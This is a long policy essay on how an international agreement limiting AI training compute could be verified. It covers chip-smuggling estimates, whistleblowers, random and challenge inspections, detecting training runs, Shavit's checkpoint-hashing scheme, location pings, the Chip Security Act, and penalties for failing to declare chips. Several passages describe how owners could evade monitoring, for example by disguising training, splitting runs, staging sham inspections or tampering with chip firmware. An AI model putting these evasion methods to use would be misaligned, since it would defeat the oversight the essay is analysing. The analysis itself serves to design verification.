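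A stocktake of this kind has already raised suspicions about Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia counted Megaspeed's equipment, it found about 86,000, so about 50,000 were missing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the difference between the two counts does not prove where the chips went.

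Customs records allow a similar comparison between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it might also have innocent causes, since customs offices can treat goods that pass through a third country differently. The comparison works only for large flows, because two servers with eight H100s each would add about $500,000 to the imports, or roughly one part in 7,600.

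C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions in Chinese government records and trade data. In government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips within larger contracts. In the trade data, it found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and considers its totals almost certainly too low. Some valuable shipments had suspiciously round import values and no recorded weight, freight or insurance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

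Financial records can reveal who paid for a shipment and who controls the company that received it. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence, and Appendix D of the MIRI draft does not treat it as a separate method. Financial intelligence would work best for large purchases. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million at the 2025 price, and few unknown companies can explain a payment of that size. Sixteen H100s would cost about $500,000, an ordinary purchase for a medium-sized business. Shell companies also make it hard to identify the real buyer, as C4ADS found when it tried to establish who ultimately owned Megaspeed.

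### What smuggling shows about tracing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and investigators have been trying to trace smuggled chips since then. In the latest detailed estimate, Epoch AI puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. That much hardware would fill more than 41,000 clusters at MIRI's threshold.

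Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. One method starts with the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news investigations allege were diverted from legitimate supply chains or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25%. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

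The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips for themselves. This gives about 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
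| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, drew part of its evidence from 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed to have an average of about 1,200 GPUs in listings for servers and 400 in listings for separate cards. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS (2025) calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

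The three estimates are closely related, so they confirm each other less than they appear to. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its method for the black market largely from CNAS. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, and Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where about 25% and 33% of cases are detected.

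Almost nine-tenths of the 280,000 documented H100-equivalents come from two sets of allegations, about Megaspeed and about employees of the server maker Supermicro. Big schemes leave invoices, warehouses and missing stock. The smaller cases in Epoch AI's list come from prosecutions and from reporters who got sellers to talk. None of the estimates includes chips that stayed outside China. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* reports that a gap in the American rules may have let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy the best chips without a licence for almost a year from May 2025. One industry source it cites put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands.

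American officials have become increasingly open about chip smuggling. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025, citing the Financial Times). In December the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, David Peters, said, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on." *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that a member of Congress complained that Peters's bureau had only 11 officers checking on buyers overseas, and that Peters agreed more staff would help.

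On 22 November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, acknowledged in a television interview that some chips "have ended up in places that they should not". IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China* adds that investigators have not established how many of Megaspeed's imports, if any, reached Chinese customers. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The department had begun looking into the company in 2024.

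Smuggling is an imperfect guide to how a declaration regime would work, because selling chips that the United States has banned from export is not illegal in China, and American investigators cannot search Chinese warehouses. A government looking for chips on its own territory would have police, tax records and the cooperation of local sellers, so it ought to miss a smaller share. The smuggling figures are a better guide to what would happen if a state joined an agreement and then ignored violations. Foreign inspectors there would be in roughly the same position as those 11 officers, unless the agreement gave them much better access.

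### People who might talk

A large data centre needs researchers, electricians, cooling engineers, guards and suppliers, and any of them might report it. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 300 people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If ten people know, it is less than 10%. The 1% is only an illustration, and people who work together influence each other, but at other rates the chance of a report would still rise with the number of people who know.

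A whistleblower scheme is meant to raise that percentage. MIRI says its draft offers incentives and safe harbour (protection from punishment) to researchers who report secret projects. Scher and colleagues would also have national leaders present reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. They expect many people to come forward, because governments would adopt such a strict agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. That is plausible for a company where staff learn by accident what their employer is doing, but less convincing for a secret project that recruits people who reject the agreement or whose families the government can threaten.

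Whistleblowers would be most useful to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways to learn about a secret state project. Reporting such a project would also carry the greatest risk for the informant. Treaty protections do little for an engineer who has to go on living in the country she has reported, unless other member countries are ready to take her in.

For small clusters, illegal traders may be better sources of information than employees. Scher and colleagues want police to pose as buyers and sellers of chips. They also want police to watch smugglers and repair shops, because someone could assemble a cluster from repaired parts. Sixteen chips might come from a single seller, whose customer list could expose other buyers. Scher and colleagues would leave sting operations to each state's own police, since undercover work in another country would violate that country's sovereignty.

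### Inspections at short notice

Most of these methods produce suspicions, which inspectors then have to check in person. In a challenge inspection, they visit a suspected site with little warning, so that the owner has no time to clear it. National law would limit when they could enter private premises. Inspectors would immediately see the racks and cooling equipment in a large data centre, but two servers in a storeroom are much easier to overlook or move, which may be why Scher and colleagues rate inspections as only somewhat useful at 16 H100-equivalents.

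Inspections need to be prompt and independent of the hardware's owner, who could otherwise mislead the inspectors. At the February 2026 hearing, members of Congress asked whether China was delaying American checks on buyers there. Peters had seen no evidence of long obstruction but agreed that delays of a year would be unreasonable. In the smuggling case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, one defendant allegedly helped stage sham inspections to mislead American officials about where the chips had gone, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

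Inspectors can also visit sites at random, without any suspicion. If a share f of the sites is in violation and inspectors visit n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose there are 20,000 buildings where someone might plausibly keep chips, and inspectors visit 500 at random. A small violator uses four of them, so the fraction f is 0.0002 and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9998^500, or about 10%. A large violator uses 1,000, so f is 0.05 and the chance is practically 100%. Inspectors would need only 59 visits for a 95% chance of catching the large violator. They would need about 10,500 for the same chance of catching the small one, more than half the total, even if they never visited the same building twice.

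Two of these assumptions favour the inspectors. The United States alone has millions of commercial buildings that could supply 20 kilowatts, so there may be far more than 20,000 candidates. Inspectors may also fail to recognise a violation, because a site with 16 H100s is legal unless its operator is secretly using it together with other sites. The table shows how the result of 500 visits changes if inspectors recognise only one violation in ten.

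| Sites in violation | Candidate buildings | Chance if inspectors recognise every violation | Chance if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | Almost 100% | 92% |
| 4 | 1 million | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 39% | 5% |

Random visits to a million buildings would be a poor way to find even a large network. Inspectors would do much better to narrow the list first, using sales records, electricity bills and tips. Electricity records and satellite images are particularly useful together, because a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual power bill. But below about 100 H100-equivalents, neither narrows the list much, and the authority would have to rely on purchase records and informants.

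### Too many places to look

MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents may create more possible hiding places than any authority can watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 100 kilowatts. A cluster at the threshold needs only about a fifth of that power and could sit in an office, a workshop or a garage. They say progress may be easier in tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones, so they do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on better detection.

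MIRI replies that one small site is not dangerous, because training a frontier-scale model would take a great many of them. Technicians would have to visit each site to set it up and maintain it, and MIRI thinks no one could guarantee that none of them would talk. An inspector who found one site might also find evidence linking it to the rest. Buying enough chips for all the sites would be hard to conceal, particularly after governments had catalogued most of the existing stock.

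The reply is persuasive for violations on that scale, because thousands of sites would involve many people who might talk and many purchases that might attract notice. Concentrating the chips in a few large buildings would make each site easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about governments, which they think could actively conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger size to be difficult to hide.

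But the reply does not cover the smallest violation that MIRI wants to prevent. In Rahman's simulation, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit needed only a few sites. A handful of people could operate them, so leaks would be unlikely, and random inspections would almost certainly miss them. The authority's best chance of detection would be to notice the missing chips in a seller's records, but smuggled chips may never appear there under the real buyer's name.

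Much therefore depends on how dangerous a model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would be. If superintelligence needs far more computation than that, an authority could miss many small offenders and still prevent a disaster. If better training methods lowered the requirement to that level, the authority would have to find almost every cluster, and none of the detection methods in Appendix D could guarantee that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a harder case, where thousands of consumer devices could train a dangerous model together, and checks designed for AI chips would not cover those devices.

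## How declared hardware would be monitored

An authority can learn from a register that a company has 10,000 H100s in a certain building. The company might be using them to answer customers' questions with a finished model, which the MIRI draft would allow, or to train a model that the draft would ban, and the racks look the same either way. Chip-use verification is the set of methods for telling these uses apart. Inspectors would first work out whether the chips are training a model, then estimate how much computation the job has used, and finally check part of the owner's account by repeating some of the work.

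### Recognising and measuring a training run

Training keeps chips at high power for days or weeks, with constant traffic between them. Chips that run finished models exchange much less data, and their load rises and falls with demand. Software can learn to distinguish the two from power use, network traffic, and each chip's processor and memory use. According to Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

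Where training runs are rare, 95% accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If ten of a data centre's 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag about 59 jobs, and about 50 of those would not be training runs. Inspectors could tolerate that if a flag only prompted them to ask about the job.

Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem, because nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who makes training look like something else. An owner could do this by having the chips exchange updates less often. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Training is also becoming harder to recognise. In some newer methods, a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones, so much of the training consists of running the model (inference). Ansari warns that the line between training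 and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

Once inspectors know that a job is a training run, they can estimate its size from the number of chips and the hours they worked. A thousand H100s running for ten days can perform at most

1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 864,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP

at 16-bit precision. That is below MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could clear the run without knowing how efficiently the chips worked. But with 8-bit numbers the ceiling doubles to 1.7 × 10^24, and they would need better evidence.

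An electricity meter can confirm that the chips were running. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation or a study of molecules might draw power just as steadily, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power readings alone would lead to a false accusation.

A developer could also divide one training run into many small ones. Training BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which a developer could present as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP, none above MIRI's proposed threshold for requiring approval. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the computation from every job that contributed to a model, including earlier jobs that later ones continued, and they would need a record of the model itself to do so.

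### Shavit's scheme

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to create such a record. He built on an earlier idea called proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves evidence during training so that someone else can later repeat parts of it. Shavit adapted this to an owner who might want to deceive a regulator. His scheme works roughly as follows:

1. While a chip is training a model, its built-in software (firmware) takes a snapshot of the model's parameters at intervals.
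2. The chip computes a hash of each snapshot, a cryptographic fingerprint that exposes any later change without revealing the parameters. It stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The owner keeps a fuller account of the run, including the snapshots and the data used between them.
4. Inspectors select some chips, read their hashes and ask the owner to show which declared run each one came from.
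5. They then start from one saved snapshot, repeat the training up to the next, and check whether they get the same result.

Inspectors can detect extensive falsification by repeating a small part of a run. If an owner divided a run into 1,000 segments and falsified 100 of them, inspectors who repeated 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one false segment, using only 5% of the original computation. If the owner had falsified a single segment, the chance would be just 5%. Rounding can make results vary slightly between machines, so inspectors would have to allow small discrepancies, and a careful cheat might exploit that allowance.

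The hashes on the chips are needed because an owner can report some jobs honestly and leave others out. Suppose the declared jobs in a data centre with 10,000 H100s account for 95% of the chips' working time. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 500 chips, which at 40% utilisation could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two months. Each chip's own record would let inspectors ask what the chip was doing during the missing hours. The snapshots would also reveal a run divided into several jobs, because each job's first snapshot would match the previous job's last.

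Shavit's scheme remains a proposal. It requires firmware that owners cannot alter, and he left fully secure and efficient protocols to future research.

### What later work changed

Researchers have since looked for more secure places to keep the record. James Petrie and colleagues proposed FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a design that puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. All data going to or from the chip passes through this processor, which can count the FLOP and sign a report of the result. The report could also help an owner prove that a chip ran no secret jobs, by showing that the declared jobs account for all the computation it performed.

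Another approach uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that even its owner cannot look into. The H100 has one, and it can produce a signed statement about the software running on the chip. An owner could use these statements to prove that a job followed the rules without showing inspectors the model or the data. But in the implementations that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews, the protection does not extend across the many chips that developers use together to train large models. Nvidia has indicated that later products will support protection across multiple chips.

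Limiting how chips can be networked would make much of the investigation unnecessary. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, propose letting each chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of approved chips, which would stop an owner from assembling a cluster large enough for a banned training run. No chip yet enforces such a limit, according to Ansari, and training methods that need less communication between chips would make it less effective.

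### Tools available now and later

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware measures from "currently deployable" to "speculative", based on a literature review. Where sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. The table covers the measures most relevant to declared chips, from least to most intrusive.

| Tool | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing records | In use | They omit chips that owners run for themselves |
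| Software that recognises training | Works with cooperative users | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Power measurement | In use for rough estimates | It cannot identify the type of work |
| Inspectors on site | Available | They see little of what happens between visits |
| Location checks by software | Demonstrated, close to wide use | They cannot detect short moves |
| Secure FLOP meters and training records in chips | Proposed, with no working prototype | Years of development |
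| Licences and off-switches in chips | Proposed, though some chips have similar commercial features | Whoever controls them could abuse them |
| Approval of each large run by several governments | Speculative | Nobody has designed the procedure |

Cloud providers already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggest that providers keep a running total for each customer and issue a warning when it reaches a set fraction of a legal limit. A provider could do this without looking at the customer's code or data. A company that owns its chips has no billing records for them, so the law would have to require it to keep similar logs, and inspectors would need a way to check them.

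On-site inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips, read the meters and compare both with the logs. But a single visit may prove little, because the chips can be moved afterwards. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

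The most demanding form of auditing would combine short-notice visits, continuous monitoring, checks of each chip's identity and destructive inspection of a few chips for hidden changes. The researchers who defined that standard do not think it is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could have exposed the Malaysian smuggler without another visit. In the best-known version, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a coded question. The chip answers with a signature that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

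d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a data centre in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in another device close to the server. A slow reply is harder to interpret because the chip may have moved or the network may be congested.

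Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. According to one detailed analysis, setting it up and maintaining it with a few dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is less than the price of 33 H100s.

The method is much better suited to export controls than to a domestic register. A difference of one millisecond corresponds to up to 150 kilometres, so a company could move chips from a declared hall to a warehouse across town and still pass the test. An inspector could put a landmark server in the hall itself, but even with a delay of ten microseconds, the chips could be up to 1.5 kilometres away. The authority would still depend on visits and seals to detect moves within a city.

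### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require some form of location check for exported chips. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and the Senate version published by the U.S. Congress gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require manufacturers to build location verification into the chips it covered. A House committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

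The requirements had become much more flexible by June 2026, when Huizenga, a Republican congressman, offered his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives the Secretary a year to issue a final rule. Exporters could comply through regular audits at the customer's site or through location pings. In some cases, a reliable company could instead confirm at intervals that it still had all the chips. The text does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to chips, or any mechanism that would limit how they work, such as a kill switch. It also exempts hardware neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards.

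The amendment would allow, but not require, the Secretary to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad, much like the register in a declaration regime. The Secretary could also require designers, sellers and others to supply the details. But none of the Act's requirements would apply to chips inside the United States, so the American government could end up with a better record of American chips abroad than of those at home.

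The Act's chances improved sharply on 3 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed that day to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

### Nvidia's change of position

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Act and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could certainly comply, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. In September the Center for Security and Emerging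 Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded that pings would also be the cheapest option.

Nvidia already had suitable software, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 for customers to install and monitor their chips. The software estimates a chip's location from network delays and other data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, by early November 2026 Nvidia required cloud providers in the region to use the software if they wanted official partner status, but Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

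On 30 November, under pressure over its dealings with Megaspeed, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. It also promised to visit customers after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that more than 100,000 GPUs are already covered, a very small part of the world's stock.

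These measures largely settle whether tracking is technically possible, but they are weaker than a legal duty. Nvidia chooses which customers to include, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalty for those who fail to comply. The software also has to resist tampering by the customers who install it, and Nvidia has not said how well it would.

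### Functions built into chips

Chips that measured their own work could save inspectors much effort. H100s already have counters for FLOP, memory use and traffic between chips. Reading these would be easiest, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner may be able to alter them through the firmware. Ansari considers them suitable for cooperative companies but weak against an owner determined to cheat.

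Petrie proposes scattering thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each would control an essential function and would need a new digital licence to keep working. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but they would be exposed across the surface of the chip. The FlexHEG guarantee processor is easier to protect because everything is in one enclosure, but if an attacker gets in, the whole system fails. The processor might also slow the chip down because all traffic passes through it, and nobody has published a measurement of how much.

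Licences would allow control of hardware as well as monitoring. Under a proposal called offline licensing, each licence permits a chip to do a certain amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops. In one version, performance falls to 1% of normal. Intel has sold a product based on a similar principle, in which customers pay to activate extra features on processors they have already bought. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects.

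By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, the functions would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An agreement on MIRI's timetable would therefore have to rely on inspectors, meters and logs for its first several years.

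### Trade secrets and personal data

The records most useful to an inspector are also the most valuable to a competitor. An inspector who checks a training run by repeating part of it needs the model's parameters and the training data, which may include personal information. Even a log of chip use could reveal that a company is preparing a new product. A cloud provider's records cover thousands of customers who are not suspected of anything, and European privacy law may restrict sending those records to the United States.

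A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but Shavit judged it far too inefficient for large training runs. He suggested instead that the owner and the inspectors agree on a neutral cluster they both trust and repeat the work there. The inspectors would learn only whether the result matched. For routine checks, an authority could receive the number of chip-hours used and hashes of the files, which would stay with the owner.

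These precautions reduce how much information leaks, but they also limit what an inspector can verify. An inspector can use a hash to confirm that a model is the one the owner declared, but can't tell whether the owner trained it on forbidden data unless someone also examines the data.

### Back doors

Owners will suspect that a government able to query their chips can also spy on them. A precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s that the US National Security Agency designed with a back door that let officials read private communications. CNAS contrasts it with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and computers, which blocks unauthorised software while protecting the owner's privacy.

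A location ping is closer to Apple's device, since it can confirm that a chip is outside a certain country without revealing the chip's exact address or what it is being used for. For more complicated functions, Petrie and colleagues recommend published, open-source designs that outside experts can examine. Publishing a design would not reveal a weakness someone secretly added during manufacturing, so buyers would also want independent laboratories to take apart a sample of finished chips.

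A government or hacker who gained control of an off-switch could shut down other people's data centres. Some designs would require several governments to approve the switch's use. Importing countries might still refuse to depend on hardware that others could disable. A system that only reports information would be easier for them to accept.

### Tampering

How much protection a chip needs depends on who has it. A company that wants to avoid paperwork might alter the firmware or disguise its workloads, and existing safeguards such as signed firmware can prevent much of this. A well-funded criminal group could also measure a chip's power use to work out its secret key, or disturb its voltage so that it skips a check. The H100's protections were meant for cloud customers who share a machine, and they do not cover these physical attacks. Researchers also repeatedly broke into Intel's SGX, an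 earlier protected area for ordinary computer processors.

States have laboratories that can edit the circuits of an individual chip. Doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive, so Ansari thinks a weakness planted in the design or at the factory is the greater threat. He argues that chips do not need perfect protection if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on the same principle when it monitors nuclear sites. This approach still requires regular access to the hardware, so it cannot replace inspections.

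### Older chips

The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025 would have none of the new functions. Some of those chips can take part in location checks after a software update, as the H100 demonstrations show. Others may lack the secure components needed to prove their identity.

Monitoring equipment for these chips would have to sit outside them. Inspectors could meter the power to each rack and the traffic between servers, seal the cabinets, and compare serial numbers with the register. This works best where many chips share a building, which is one reason MIRI wants small clusters moved into common facilities. The problem should shrink as old chips wear out. An authority could speed this up by buying them back or by offering lighter inspections to owners who replaced them. CNAS suggests a similar incentive for exports, exempting chips with approved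 security functions from new restrictions.

### Twenty chips and a hundred thousand

The right intensity of monitoring depends mainly on how much an owner could do before anyone noticed. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a laboratory with 20 H100s needs about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 needs about four minutes and seven hours. An authority that matched the burden to those speeds might ask for something like this:

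| | 20 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A log of chip-hours, filed every quarter | A continuous log for each customer and large job |
| Measurement | One sealed power meter | Power and network meters in every hall |
| Inspectors | A visit every three months to count all the chips | A permanent team that examines chips at random |
| Repeated work | A few hours on a single chip, if a question arises | A neutral cluster that regularly repeats about 1% of training |
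| New chip functions | None at first | Required in new purchases once available |

At the larger site, inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips had done undeclared work and kept a record of it, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Repeating 1% of the site's work would take about 1,000 H100s, costing $31 million at the 2025 price, compared with $3.1 billion for the data centre's own chips.

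Quarterly visits would let inspectors catch the laboratory long before it reached 10^24 FLOP. They would not reliably catch a run above 10^22, because the laboratory could do about six times that much in three months. The authority would have to rely on the log, or ask for much closer supervision of a group that poses little danger. O'Gara and colleagues think governments should concentrate on the largest developers, which are few and each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They consider this more practical and more desirable than monitoring start-ups and academic researchers.

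MIRI's threshold rules out that choice, since a laboratory with 20 H100s has a covered cluster and would have to move it into a monitored facility. Fifty such laboratories could share one hall of 1,000 chips, where one team of inspectors could replace 200 separate visits a year. Each laboratory would avoid inspections on its own premises, but it would have to trust the facility's operator with its research.

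## The offences and their penalties

An owner can break a declaration law by missing a deadline or by hiding a data centre to train a banned model. A single penalty for "non-compliance" would be too harsh for the first or too lenient for the second, so legislators would need separate offences. For each offence, they would have to decide what the defendant must have done and what they must have known or intended, which lawyers call the mental element. They would also have to decide which of the people involved with a cluster should be liable.

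### Six offences

No country yet has a general duty to declare AI hardware, so no statute defines these offences. The table shows how a statute might define them, based on American law on weapons, exports and cash transactions.

| Offence | Conduct | Mental element | Who would normally be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late filing | Declaring a covered cluster after the deadline | None, for a civil fine | The company or institution that must file |
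| Failure to declare | Holding a covered cluster and filing nothing | Knowledge of the chips and of the duty | The company, and any director who knew and could have filed |
| False declaration | Leaving out chips, or giving a false address or owner | Knowledge that the statement is false | The company, the person who signed and anyone who supplied false figures |
| Splitting | Dividing chips between sites or companies to stay below the threshold | Purpose of avoiding the duty | Whoever planned it |
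| Obstruction | Refusing entry, moving chips before a visit or altering logs | Intent to impede the inspectors | Anyone who did it, including employees and landlords |
| Prohibited training on undeclared chips | Running a job above the legal limit on hidden hardware | Knowledge that the chips are undeclared, and at least recklessness about the size of the run | Those who ordered the run, and engineers or suppliers who knowingly helped |

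Late filing and failure to declare overlap, since every late filer has for a time declared nothing. One way to separate them is to treat the offence as late filing if the owner comes forward before the authority makes contact, and as failure to declare otherwise. This rewards owners for correcting their own mistakes.

A delay in declaring chips is more serious when there are more of them, because 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, while 20 need four years. H.R. 9183, a bill on environmental reports from AI data centres, would allow six months before any penalty. That is generous even for reporting electricity use, and a firm with 1,000 H100s could finish six banned runs in that time.

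The general US false-statements statute (18 U.S.C. 1001) already makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to a federal agency about a material fact, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The statute may not cover an owner who files nothing. If a declaration law had no separate offence for failing to declare, an owner with something to hide would be safer filing nothing than filing a false declaration.

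### Who should answer for a cluster

The company is the obvious defendant, because it owns the chips and has to declare them. Under American federal law, a company is responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Courts cannot imprison a company, so the available penalties are fines, forfeiture of the chips and loss of permission to operate.

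It is harder to decide when a director should be liable for a company's failure to declare. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he took part in the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. He was fined $250. Legislators could use the same rule to fine a director for a late declaration, but it would be a poor basis for a long prison sentence.

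An engineer usually knows what hardware the company has but may not know what it has told the government. She should be liable for her own acts, such as altering a log or working on a training run she knows is illegal, but not for someone else's failure to file a declaration.

The landlord of an ordinary warehouse knows even less, and a 16-chip cluster would not make the electricity bill look unusual. Landlords should be liable if they knew about the hidden chips or were wilfully blind to them, meaning they thought the chips were probably there and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Colocation operators are in a different position if the law requires them to add up their customers' chips, because they then have a duty to ask.

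A cloud provider has to declare the chips it owns. If a customer uses them for a prohibited training run, the provider might have committed a separate offence by failing to identify the customer or to report heavy use. It should share liability for the training run only if it knew what the customer was doing.

### What a defendant must know

Four levels of mental element are relevant to these offences. Under strict liability, the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. A reckless defendant was aware of a serious risk and took it anyway. A knowing defendant was aware of the relevant facts, such as how many chips were in the room. Wilfulness usually means that the defendant also knew the conduct was illegal. The US Supreme Court has addressed most of these distinctions in cases about registration and reporting.

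*Lambert v. California* (1957) concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police after five days in the city. Virginia Lambert had a conviction for forgery and had lived there for more than seven years without registering. The trial court would not let her argue that she had never heard of the duty. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction for failing to register by five votes to four. It reasoned that she had only stayed in the city, and that nothing about living there would have prompted her to ask about a register. It held that due process required proof that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty.

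The Court reached the opposite result in *United States v. Freed* (1971). Federal law bans the possession of certain unregistered weapons, and the Court held that prosecutors did not have to show the defendants knew their hand grenades were unregistered. It reasoned that people would hardly be surprised to learn that possessing hand grenades is not an innocent act.

A server full of AI chips is somewhere between these examples. It is an ordinary business purchase, and a buyer who missed the news might have no reason to suspect it must be registered. But a company that spends $31 million on 1,000 H100s has lawyers, and courts would expect it to find out which rules apply. The problem is worst just above MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, where an internet café with 40 gaming cards could be breaking the law with no more warning than Lambert had.

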